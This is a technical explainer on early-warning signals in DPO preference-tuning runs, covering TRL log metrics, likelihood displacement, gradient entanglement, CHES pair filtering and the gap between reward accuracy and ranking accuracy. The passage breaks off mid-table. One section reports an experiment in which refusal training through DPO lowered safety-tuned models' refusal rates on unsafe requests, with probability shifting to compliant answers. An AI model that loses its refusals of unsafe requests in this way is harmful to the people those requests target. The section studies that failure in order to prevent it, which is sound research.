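# Early-warning signals that a preference-tuning run is degenerating

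## What does a preference-tuning run log, and how can it fail?

Preference tuning is a late stage of language model training, when the model already writes fluent text and usually follows instructions. The training data are preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. A person or another model has marked the chosen response as the better of the two. Training shifts the model's probabilities towards responses like the chosen ones.

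The older way of using such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a reward model, a separate network, to score responses. They then have the language model write new responses and train it to score higher. Offline preference optimization drops both the reward model and the new responses, and trains the language model on a fixed set of pairs. Its standard method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) and tested on models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO is still in regular use, and Lambert's textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* traces the method and its variants from Zephyr-β in October 2023 through Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 to Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 in 2025.

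An offline run never has to generate new responses, which saves compute but removes the easiest way to notice trouble. At each step, it computes the probability the model assigns to existing text, and almost everything in the training log describes these probabilities. Often another model wrote the text. Lambert reports that for Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, the chosen responses came from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 and the rejected ones from the 0.6-billion-parameter version.

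### The policy, the reference model and beta

A DPO run uses a policy, which is the model being trained, and a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before training. This copy is the default in the open-source training library TRL, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation.

Both models assign a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. The log-probability of a whole response is the sum of the natural logarithms of those probabilities, measured in nats. It becomes more negative as the response gets longer. For example, a 150-token response whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.26 has a log-probability of about −200 nats. The log-ratio is the policy's log-probability minus the reference model's. If training started from the reference model, the log-ratio measures how many nats more or less likely the response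 has become during training.

Beta enters through the objective that DPO takes over from reinforcement learning, which is to maximize

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, so a high beta heavily penalizes movement away from the reference model. TRL's default beta is 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues used the same value for most of their experiments and 0.5 for summarization.

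This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Solving the same equation for the reward gives β times the log-ratio, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Two responses to one prompt share that term, so it cancels in a comparison, and the loss that remains needs no reward model:

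loss = −log σ( β·[log π(chosen) − log π_ref(chosen)] − β·[log π(rejected) − log π_ref(rejected)] )

Here π is the policy's probability for a response and π_ref the reference model's. From the inside out:

- The first square bracket is the chosen response's log-ratio, the second the rejected response's.
- Beta times a log-ratio is an implicit reward. TRL logs it as a "reward", although no reward model has scored anything.
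- The chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's is the reward margin.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). It turns the margin into the probability that a rater would prefer the chosen response, under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons.
- The negative logarithm turns that probability into something to minimize. At a margin of zero, where a standard run starts, the loss is log 2, or 0.693. It approaches zero as the margin grows.

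The cancelled term matters for monitoring because DPO acts on the relative margin between the two responses and leaves their absolute log-probabilities free. Subtracting 15 nats from both log-probabilities, for example, doesn't change the loss. As *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out, two policies can therefore improve the same objective while moving probability in quite different ways.

Beta also restrains the policy less firmly than the objective suggests. Lambert describes it as setting the KL distance explicitly, but Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) found a case where that description fails, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If raters always prefer one response to another, the Bradley-Terry model can represent that certainty only as an infinite difference in reward, and the optimal policy then gives the rejected response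 zero probability whatever beta is. Real raters disagree more than that, but with only one label per pair, the data look certain even where one person in five would have chosen the other way. Beta does fix how much separation a given margin takes. A margin of 3.5 takes 35 nats at a beta of 0.1, and 7 nats at 0.5.

Three other losses change the shape of this one:

- IPO, the remedy that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, uses a squared error, so the difference between the two log-ratios has a finite target of 1/(2τ) nats (τ plays the part of beta) and overshooting costs as much as falling short.
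- SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen presented in *SimPO* (2024), has no reference model, works with log-probability per token, and adds a target margin by which the chosen response should lead.
- A hinge loss, as in the earlier method SLiC-HF, falls in a straight line until the chosen response leads by a set amount and is flat from there on.

A SimPO "reward" is thus a scaled per-token log-probability, and its curves are not comparable with those of a DPO run.

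### One pair, worked through

For example, suppose beta is 0.1 and the reference model assigns a log-probability of −200 nats to the chosen response in a pair and −210 to the rejected one. After training, the policy assigns them −215 and −260. The log-ratios are −15 and −50, so the rewards are −1.5 and −5, and the margin is 3.5.

| Quantity | Name in the TRL log | At the start | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
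| Chosen log-probability | logps/chosen | −200 | −215 |
| Rejected log-probability | logps/rejected | −210 | −260 |
| Implicit reward, chosen | rewards/chosen | 0 | −1.5 |
| Implicit reward, rejected | rewards/rejected | 0 | −5.0 |
| Reward margin | rewards/margins | 0 | 3.5 |
| Reward accuracy (one pair) | rewards/accuracies | 0 | 1 |
| Loss | loss | 0.693 | 0.030 |

The chosen response has become e^15 (about 3 million) times less likely, but a dashboard would show a successful run, with the loss down by more than 95%, a wide margin and perfect accuracy. A policy that ended at −195 and −240 would have made the chosen response more likely, with the same margin of 3.5 and the same loss.

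A 15-nat drop makes a response about 3 million times less likely, but its effect depends on how the drop is distributed across tokens. Spread evenly over 150 tokens, it makes each about 10% less likely and a reader might notice nothing, whereas a drop concentrated in three tokens makes each about 150 times less likely. The log records only the total, so it doesn't show how the drop was distributed. It also omits text outside the pair, some of which must have become more likely because probabilities add up to one.

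The other losses would have treated this pair, whose log-ratios differ by 35 nats, differently. IPO with τ at 0.1 has a target difference of 5, so it would reduce the gap. TRL's hinge loss with a beta of 0.1 has no gradient once the difference passes 10. DPO keeps increasing the difference, but its gradient shrinks as the difference grows.

Real logs have the same shape. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, on 100 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data. Between epoch 1 and epoch 1,000, the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3 and that of the rejected responses fell from −258.9 to −436.9, so the gap widened from 11.7 to 128.6 nats. A thousand epochs on 100 pairs is far from normal practice, but the direction of these changes is normal. Lambert writes that both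 probabilities often decrease, the rejected one more, and Hugging Face likewise describes DPO as working mainly by suppressing rejected responses. The fall in the chosen log-probability is called likelihood displacement and does not by itself show damage.

### What the log contains and what takes extra work

TRL records a few more quantities than the table shows.

The gradient norm measures how strongly the current batch pushes on the parameters overall. TRL logs it before clipping (scaling down oversized gradients) and clips at 1.0 by default, so a gradient with a logged norm of 40 reaches the optimizer with a norm of 1. In DPO, each pair's gradient is multiplied by β·σ(−margin), so a pair has less influence as its margin grows. For the worked pair, this factor falls from 0.05 to about 0.003, while hard pairs keep their weight. In GPT-2 runs on 1,000 pairs, Sasaki and Sato found that the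 top tenth of pairs held about 11% of the accumulated weight early on and 40 to 44% after 1,000 epochs. Late in a long run, the gradient norm may therefore reflect a small and unusual part of the data.

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is −Σ p log p over the vocabulary, and it is zero when one token has all the probability. TRL averages it over the responses in the dataset, so it measures how concentrated the policy's predictions are on that text, which may differ from how concentrated they are on text the policy generates.

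Two different metrics have "accuracy" in their names. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. Mean token accuracy is the share of tokens in the chosen response that match the policy's most likely next token.

Some of these figures are easy to misread. In the Hugging Face forum thread *DPO - Metric Interpretation*, a newcomer sees the chosen reward rise to 15 and the rejected reward fall to −35 and asks what the numbers mean. These rewards are log-ratios scaled by beta, so at the default beta they would represent an increase of 150 nats and a decrease of 350, both very large changes. Logged log-probabilities in the hundreds, like those of Sasaki and Sato, are sums over whole responses, averaged over pairs. The documentation's wording could also be read as describing a per-token average, which would usually be in single digits.

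TRL also defaults to running no evaluation on held-out pairs and making three passes through the training set. Unless the user changes these settings, every curve is computed on training pairs, and after the first pass the policy has already been trained on all of them.

The standard log includes nothing the policy has written. A user has to add the following, for instance through the hooks that TRL provides for custom code:

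- Text samples. The policy answers a fixed list of prompts at regular intervals and someone, or some program, reads the answers.
- Length of generated text, counted on those same samples.
- Reverse KL divergence, which averages the log-ratio over responses that the policy itself has written. It takes fresh samples and a pass through both models to score them. The logged rewards cannot stand in for it: both log-ratios in the worked pair are negative, and a KL divergence never is. (Forward KL averages over the reference model's samples instead, with the sign of the log-ratio reversed.)
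- Benchmark scores, from tests with known answers such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.
- Win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's response to a comparison response. The judge is usually another language model. AlpacaEval 2, a common version in 2024, has 805 prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and opponent. It also has a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's taste for long answers.

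### Four kinds of failure

Collapse shows up across responses. Answers to unrelated prompts converge on the same few words, or stop making sense altogether.

Repetition occurs within a single response when a word, phrase or paragraph loops, often until the response reaches the length limit. Rafailov and colleagues published an extreme example in 2023. They trained a model to raise the log-probability of chosen responses and lower that of rejected ones directly, without DPO's weighting of each pair. When asked to summarize forum posts, the model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" over and over. It did this for two unrelated posts, so this was collapse as well as repetition. They attributed this to the unconstrained lowering of the rejected responses' likelihood. DPO gives a pair less weight once its margin is wide, which weakens that pressure but sets no lower limit on the likelihood.

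Verbosity drift is a rise in response length from checkpoint to checkpoint with no matching gain in content. One symptom is a raw win rate that is higher than the length-controlled one. When Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with CPO, another offline method, its win rate was 28.8% raw and 23.8% with length controlled. Length alone is weak evidence of drift, since a longer answer may simply contain more, and in their comparisons the methods with longer responses did not reliably win more. Verbosity can also occur together with repetition. Removing the per-token averaging from SimPO produced long, repetitive text, and on Mistral-7B the length-controlled win rate dropped from 21.5% to 11.9%.

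Capability loss is the hardest of the four to see, because the text still reads well and only a test reveals the loss. When Meng and colleagues applied DPO to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate rose from 26.0% to 40.3%, but the GSM8K score fell from 68.7 to 49.8. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly moved (67.1 to 66.9). Someone who watched only the win rate would have released this model. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the same method left GSM8K almost unchanged, at 40.3 compared with 40.5 before. Part of the Llama drop may be a measurement error, since Meng and colleagues list a mismatch in prompt formatting during the test among the possible causes, along with the training data and settings.

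### Signals that come before the damage

A signal can precede damage or accompany it. A rising share of repeated phrases in the policy's samples accompanies the damage, because it measures the repetition directly. Such a signal can keep a bad model from being released, but it comes too late to save the run. A preceding signal crosses its alarm level while the text is still good, and its lead time is the number of training steps between the alarm and visible damage.

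*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to online reinforcement learning, reports that warning signals appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. These include falling entropy, shrinking spread among rewards, and spikes in KL divergence and gradient norm. The guide recommends setting alarm levels before the run starts. Little of this carries over directly to offline preference tuning. The reward spread comes from scoring fresh responses, which an offline run does not have, and KL divergence needs extra sampling. Gradient norm and entropy remain available, but the logged entropy is measured on the dataset's text rather than on fresh responses.

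For offline runs, *ECHO* (2026) proposes tracking a common-mode offset, which is a shift in the model's final hidden states that chosen and rejected responses share. It reports that the offset appears before vocabulary collapse and that standard ranking metrics give no such early sign. This evidence comes from completed runs, and identifying a warning once the outcome is known is much easier than acting on one during a run.

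Measuring lead time also requires knowing when the damage began, and default settings make that difficult. TRL logs metrics every 10 steps but saves a checkpoint only every 500. Meng and colleagues settled on a single pass through the data in batches of 128 pairs. At that batch size, a run on 60,000 pairs lasts about 470 steps and ends before the first scheduled checkpoint. With text from only the finished model, nobody can tell whether a logged metric changed before the writing got worse or at the same time. Measuring a lead time of 50 steps requires sampling text at least every 50 steps.

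## Is a falling chosen log-probability a warning?

On the evidence so far, a falling chosen log-probability is a weak sign that a DPO run is degenerating. TRL logs this curve without extra computation, and it is the one most likely to alarm a newcomer, because training is meant to favour the chosen responses, yet they become less likely in most runs. The fall also occurs in healthy runs, and a model can lose a skill while the curve stays flat. Harm depends mostly on which outputs gain the probability that the chosen responses lose, and the standard log doesn't record those outputs.

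### Why both log-probabilities move together

The loss permits a fall because it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derived the condition under which one occurs. Let g_c be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, meaning the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and g_r the same for the rejected response. One step of gradient descent on a single pair changes the parameters by

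C · (g_c − g_r), where C = learning rate × β × σ(−margin)

To first order, a log-probability changes by the inner product of its own gradient with that step:

change in chosen ≈ C · (‖g_c‖² − g_c·g_r)

change in rejected ≈ C · (g_c·g_r − ‖g_r‖²)

Subtracting one from the other gives C·‖g_c − g_r‖², which cannot be negative, so the margin grows whatever happens to either response. But the chosen log-probability falls whenever g_c·g_r exceeds ‖g_c‖². Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement. With C at 0.01, three made-up pairs show the possible outcomes:

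| Length of g_c | Length of g_r | Cosine between them | Change in chosen (nats) | Change in rejected (nats) | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.3 | +0.022 | −0.072 | 0.094 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.8 | −0.008 | −0.042 | 0.034 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.8 | +0.042 | +0.008 | 0.034 |

The chosen response loses probability when the cosine between g_c and g_r is larger than |g_c|/|g_r|, which is 0.67 in the top two rows. Gradients of equal length therefore never produce a fall, however similar they are. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected gradient is often the longer one, which is why falls are so common. The bottom row shows a different problem, where the chosen curve rises but the rejected response can also be becoming more likely, which the chosen curve alone doesn't show.

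The gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities align when the two responses share wording. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages, with the right label as the chosen response and the wrong one as the rejected. When the response was the single word "Positive" or "Negative", the chosen log-probability rose. When both responses continued with the same words, it fell, and it fell further with a longer shared ending. Training pushes the probability of each shared word up after the right label and down after the wrong one. The downward push is stronger if the model gives the word a lower probability after the wrong label, as their proof assumes. On real data, *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the inner product of the two gradients in a Llama 3-8B model was positive for 71.4% of test pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset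 of answers from several models ranked by GPT-4.

This condition covers one pair at a time, but pairs also affect each other. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) proved that if responses did not influence one another, a training step would raise the probability of any response that wins more of its comparisons than the current model predicts. A response that appears only once, as the chosen one, has won its only comparison, so its probability should always rise. It did rise when they took one step on a single pair, but after one step on a whole dataset, the probabilities of many chosen responses fell. They attribute this partly to similarity in meaning between responses to different prompts.

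Whether the chosen log-probability falls also depends on the loss function. In Yuan and colleagues' runs on Mistral 7B, the chosen and rejected log-probabilities both fell under DPO, but the chosen one rose under losses with a term added to keep it from falling. A threshold based on one method's curves therefore won't transfer to another method.

### Where the probability went in single-token tests

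In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" and asked where the chosen response's lost probability goes. They call displacement benign if the probability moves to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning.

Their simplest experiment uses a single prompt and one-word answers, so the whole distribution is visible. The prompt contains a statement, and the model has to say whether it would make that statement. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate given answers), they ran DPO for 100 steps, with up to ten runs per word pair. They discarded any run in which the loss rose, to rule out instability.

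| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen word, high to later low | Words of different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

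In every row, some of the probability went to spelling variants of the chosen word, such as "yes" with a space in front, which does no harm. Words with a different meaning gained probability only where the chosen and rejected words were similar in meaning. A model scores each vocabulary entry by the inner product of that entry's vector with the final hidden state. A DPO step moves the hidden state along the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. When the two words are similar, such as "No" and "Never", the subtraction cancels the component that makes both negative answers, and the remainder can point towards "Yes".

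That account also resolves an apparent conflict between two results. Yuan and colleagues proved that the log-probability of a single-token chosen response always rises, but they assumed frozen hidden states. Razin and colleagues proved the same under that assumption, and found the falls in models whose hidden states could change.

The table gives the largest drop between any two steps, not the change from start to finish. With OLMo-1B and "Yes over No", the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.87 in the first five steps and was still 0.18 above its starting point after 100 steps. With "No over Never", "Yes" had gained 0.40 by step 5, but by step 25 a lower-case "no" had gained 0.90. The dangerous phase in that model was over within 25 steps, so a check at step 25 would have missed it.

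### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

One-word answers are a toy case, so Razin and colleagues also tried to make two safety-trained models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. They took 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests, and had each model write two responses per prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. They then trained each model with DPO for one pass over 85% of its prompts.

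Both models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals. These pairs were like the "No over Never" example, but with whole answers, and the result was similar. As the loss fell, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on the held-out prompts. Probability shifted from the chosen refusals to compliant answers. Nothing in the training data rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the change.

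This is the clearest case of a falling chosen log-probability accompanying real damage, though the training settings were aggressive. Razin and colleagues tried five learning rates and kept the largest at which the loss still ended below its starting value. That was 5 × 10⁻⁶, about eight times the rate Yang and colleagues used for a model of the same size. The experiment shows that the failure can happen, but it gives little evidence about how often it happens in ordinary runs.

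#### Flagging risky pairs before training

From their theory, Razin and colleagues derived a score for finding the pairs responsible, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Add up the model's final hidden states over the positions of the chosen response to get S_c, and do the same for the rejected response to get S_r. Then

CHES = S_c·S_r − ‖S_c‖²

The score has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, but uses summed hidden states in place of gradients. A high score means the model represents the chosen and rejected responses similarly, so training on the pair is likely to lower the chosen response's log-probability. Scoring a dataset takes one forward pass over it and no training.

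To test the CHES score, they used it to rank pairs from the preference datasets UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, then trained models on subsets of 512 pairs taken from five points in the ranking. The chosen log-probability fell further on subsets with higher scores and rose on the lowest-scoring ones. Two simpler measures, the edit distance between the texts and the similarity of their last hidden states, were not useful predictors. The raw CHES score tends to be higher for pairs with a long rejected response, because the inner products between hidden states are almost all positive and a longer response adds more of them, so they used a length-normalized version for filtering.

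In the refusal experiment, that version gave high scores to pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but above that the refusal rate fell again. Adding a supervised term to the loss also prevented the drop but raised refusals less than filtering did. Training on human-labelled pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer caused no displacement.

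The filtering result is weaker evidence for CHES than it appears, because the filtered run involved far less training as well as cleaner data. Five per cent of about 370 training pairs is 18 pairs, which fit into one batch of 32, whereas the full set takes 12 batches. None of the comparison runs used a random subset of equal size. The ranking test on UltraFeedback is better evidence because every subset had the same number of pairs, but it shows only that the score predicts displacement, not that it predicts harm. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still links displacement to pairs that are similar by model-dependent measures.

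### Why the average should fall anyway

The opposing view is that a fall is simply what a trained model looks like. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, begin with the average log-ratio over responses that the reference model itself would write. Written out as a sum over responses y, it is

Σ π_ref(y) · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The right-hand side is minus the forward KL divergence. It is zero when the policy and reference are identical and negative otherwise, so the average has to fall as soon as the policy moves away from the reference in any direction.

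Many developers fine-tune the model on the chosen responses and use the result as the reference model. The chosen responses then resemble samples from the reference model, so their average log-ratio is roughly minus the forward KL. For example, suppose a prompt has two good answers, each with a reference probability of 0.5, and both appear equally often as the chosen response. If the policy moves to 0.9 and 0.1, the log-ratios are +0.59 and −1.61, which average −0.51. The average chosen log-probability has fallen, even though the policy still gives only good answers.

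Their experiment with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and a dataset of Reddit summaries fits this account. When they ran supervised fine-tuning first, the implicit rewards of both responses fell while the margin between them grew. When they skipped it, the chosen response's reward stayed above zero and the average reward showed little trend.

The argument weakens when the chosen responses are not typical of the reference model. If they come from some other distribution q, the same algebra gives

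average chosen log-ratio = KL(q ‖ π_ref) − KL(q ‖ π)

The average now rises if training brings the policy closer to q than the reference model was. Olmo 3's chosen responses, for instance, came from a Qwen model. Unless developers have already fine-tuned the reference on such responses, the average has room to rise, and a fall means that the policy has moved further from them than it was at the start. If the reference model generated both responses in each pair, the combined average of chosen and rejected responses must fall, but the average for the chosen ones could still rise because a judge selected them. The refusal experiment used pairs of this kind, so the identity does not explain the fall in its chosen refusals.

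Supervised fine-tuning is also not the whole cause. When Razin and colleagues repeated the single-token tests without it, the probability of "Yes" in Llama-3-8B still fell from 0.94 to 0.10. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the fall to the DPO loss. It shows that this loss can also be derived from an objective that penalizes distance from the reference model only on the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset is at least as good as those in it, the optimum of that objective gives each dataset response at most 1/e of its reference probability, a fall of at least one nat in log-probability.

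These arguments explain why the chosen log-probability falls, but not how far. The average change is negative whether the forward KL is 2 nats or 200, and we can't tell from either value whether the policy now produces better text.

### When the chosen responses are worth keeping

Whether a fall is harmful depends on how good the chosen responses are compared with what the model would write otherwise. Yuan and colleagues consider a fall a real concern in distillation, where a stronger model wrote the chosen responses, and in tasks such as mathematics and coding, where they may be human demonstrations. If the chosen response is only the better of two mediocre drafts, the model may improve by becoming less likely to write it.

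*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) supports this emphasis. Better chosen responses raised scores on every benchmark when the rejected responses were held at the lowest quality, but changing the rejected responses had no consistent effect when the chosen ones were held at the highest quality.

Kim and colleagues tested better sampling directly. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, they replaced each chosen response in UltraFeedback with the one a reward model scored highest among several written by the reference model. The trained model won 52.7% of comparisons against one trained on the original pairs. After a second round, with responses sampled from the newly trained model, the figure was 58.6%. The second round makes the method partly online, so only the 52.7% result, a small gain, applies to purely offline training.

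In Kim and colleagues' theory, the DPO loss does not constrain responses that never appear in the data, so two policies with the same loss can differ completely on those responses. Better and broader sampling leaves fewer responses unconstrained. Kim and colleagues linked sampling quality to reward but did not compare chosen log-probabilities across the three models, so the win rates do not show whether such sampling also reduces displacement.

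### What it costs to hold the chosen log-probability up

If displacement were a main cause of poor models, preventing it should make models clearly better. DPO-Shift allows a direct test. It multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor f, usually a little below 1:

loss = −log σ( β·[chosen log-ratio] − f·β·[rejected log-ratio] )

Relative to DPO, one step of this method changes the chosen log-probability by an amount proportional to (1 − f)·g_c·g_r, which is positive when the two gradients align. It changes the margin by an amount proportional to (1 − f)·(g_c·g_r − ‖g_r‖²), which was negative for 81.7% of the UltraFeedback test pairs. The method therefore gives a higher chosen likelihood but a smaller margin than DPO, and lowering f increases both differences.

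At f = 0.95, Yang and colleagues report a perplexity of 4.5 on held-out chosen responses, against 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so the gap is 1.45 nats per token, or more than 200 nats over a 150-token response. Yet on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part or longer conversations that a model grades from 1 to 10, this large difference brought no gain:

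| Setting | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |

Some DPO-Shift settings beat DPO by 0.1 or 0.2 points, but the best value of f differs between the models. Strong protection, at f = 0.5, made both models clearly worse. DPO-Shift did better in head-to-head comparisons, but the judge saw the dataset's reference answer and was told to credit closeness to it, which favours a method designed to stay close to that answer. Moving f in the opposite direction, to 1.05, soon made Llama 3-8B write unreadable text.

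Work from 2026 also suggests that reducing displacement helps some models but is not a general fix. Pipano and colleagues designed SquaredPO, a loss that resists displacement, and describe its performance as competitive with DPO's. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) started from the expectation that less displacement would improve benchmark scores. Its method improved writing quality for both OLMo-7B-SFT and Mistral-7B-Instruct, but benchmark scores rose for OLMo and fell slightly for Mistral.

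### Which form of the signal is informative

The size of the fall is weak evidence of degeneration, as the DPO-Shift scores show. It is easier to interpret as a per-token average than as a sum over the whole response. Extreme values are still suspicious, because win rate tends to rise and then fall as the model moves away from the reference model, and the likelihood that gives the best results seems to lie in a middle range.

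The speed of the fall is harder to use as a warning. The formula for C implies that the curve falls faster at a higher learning rate and slows as margins widen, so speeds are comparable only between runs with the same settings and data. The studies described here did not test whether a steep fall predicts damage better than a slow one.

Comparing the chosen log-probability with the rejected one shows whether the run is learning the preference. If both fall by the same amount, the policy is changing without separating them. But a widening gap doesn't rule out harm, and neither does a steady chosen log-probability. Ye Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B with a per-token form of DPO and a supervised term that protects the chosen response. Across eight runs, the chosen reward stayed within 0.08 of zero, and more than 96% of the margin came from lowering the probability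 of rejected responses. Accuracy still fell by 30 points on one task, sorting questions into five categories.

In these experiments, damage is most closely linked to where the probability goes, which cannot be determined from the chosen and rejected log-probabilities alone. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that any probability the pair loses must go to responses outside the data. But a response with a log-probability of −200 nats has almost no probability to lose. The important change is in the many similar responses whose probabilities move with it, such as all the ways of phrasing a refusal.

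In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collect responses from the finished model, then check at each saved checkpoint whether the chosen and rejected parts of the update pushed the model towards those responses. In Pythia-2.8B, on prompts from a different dataset, the chosen part pushed towards them early in training and the rejected part did so later. A likelihood curve can't separate these effects. The method can't provide a warning during training because it needs the finished model, but it can explain a run afterwards.

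Another option during training is to log the policy's log-probability for a few fixed texts outside the preference pairs, such as refusals of unsafe requests, compliant answers to the same requests, and correct answers to test questions. This takes less compute because each text needs one forward pass and no generation. Ye Yuan measured correct answers this way and found that their log-probability fell by 0.15 nats per token on a task that lost 0.6 points of accuracy, by 1.04 on one that lost 3.5, and by 1.47 on the one that lost 30. Larger falls accompanied larger losses of accuracy, but the relation was far from proportional, so an alarm level would have to be set separately for each task. The method also detects shifts in probability only for the kinds of text that someone thought to include.

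## Do reward margin, accuracy and loss track quality?

Reward margin, reward accuracy and loss measure how well the policy orders stored pairs, which is only loosely related to the quality of its text. Good and ruined runs can have nearly the same accuracy, and the worst model can have the widest margin.

A small example comes from Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, who trained Qwen3.5-9B to handle customer-service tasks. The data were 161 pairs of actions from the model's own successful and failed attempts. Tang evaluated 16 DPO configurations and gives the training metrics of three:

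| Run | Beta | Learning rate | Steps | Accuracy | Margin | Chosen reward | Result on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 0.93 | 2.83 | +0.03 | average score up from 0.338 to 0.355 |
| Longer | 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | 0.91 | 3.93 | −0.28 | banking score down to 0.01 |
| Longer, higher rate | 0.15 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | 0.94 | 5.05 | −1.16 | severe forgetting in airline and retail tasks |

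Anyone choosing by accuracy or margin would have picked the last run. Tang found the sign of the chosen reward more useful. That makes sense when the chosen responses are worth keeping, and these were actions that had worked. But the result comes from one model, tested on the same tasks that supplied the pairs, and a chosen reward of +0.03 is barely positive.

### Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

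Reward accuracy counts a pair as correct if the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one is higher under the policy than under the reference model, even if the rejected response is still more likely. Suppose the reference model assigns log-probabilities of −210 nats to the chosen response and −200 to the rejected one, and the policy assigns −212 and −206. The log-ratios are −2 and −6, so the margin is positive and the pair counts as correct, but the policy is still about 400 times as likely to produce the rejected response.

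In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured the stricter quantity, ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the policy itself gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one. Most of the tuned models scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On AlpacaFarm, the chat versions of Zephyr, Tülu 2, Gemma and Llama 2 with about 7 billion parameters scored 40 to 42%. Length explains part of this, because chosen responses are usually longer, which lowers their total probability. When probability was measured per token, the same models scored 53 or 54%, slightly above chance.

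Perfect optimization of the DPO objective would have given median accuracies of 93 to 99% without the length correction. Chen and colleagues trace the gap to errors in the reference model. If the reference favours the rejected response by c nats, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once

loss on that pair ≤ −log σ(βc)

At a beta of 0.1, if the reference model misranks a pair by 10 nats, the loss on that pair must fall to 0.31 before the ranking is corrected. For an error of 50 nats, it must fall to 0.007. DPO gives a pair less weight as its margin widens, so few badly misranked pairs reach the loss they need. When Pythia-2.8B was trained on HH-RLHF, fewer than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong order were ranked correctly by the point of lowest validation loss.

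A policy can therefore log 95% reward accuracy and still rank many pairs wrongly. Neither reward accuracy nor ranking accuracy measures how often the policy would write either response.

### Why stored pairs say little about new text

Win rate depends on how often the policy generates each response, but accuracy doesn't. In *Preference learning made easy* (2025), Zhang and Ranganath prove that win rate is the only evaluation based on preference data alone that meets two conditions, up to an increasing transformation of the preference probability. The evaluation must score a response higher when raters are more likely to prefer it, and it must weight each prompt and response by how often it occurs. Accuracy on stored pairs fails the second condition because it gives a pair full weight even if the policy would almost never produce either response.

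A made-up prompt shows the consequence. The dataset holds one good answer and one poor answer, and all other possible answers fall into two groups:

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Stored good answer (chosen) | 0.010 | 0.012 |
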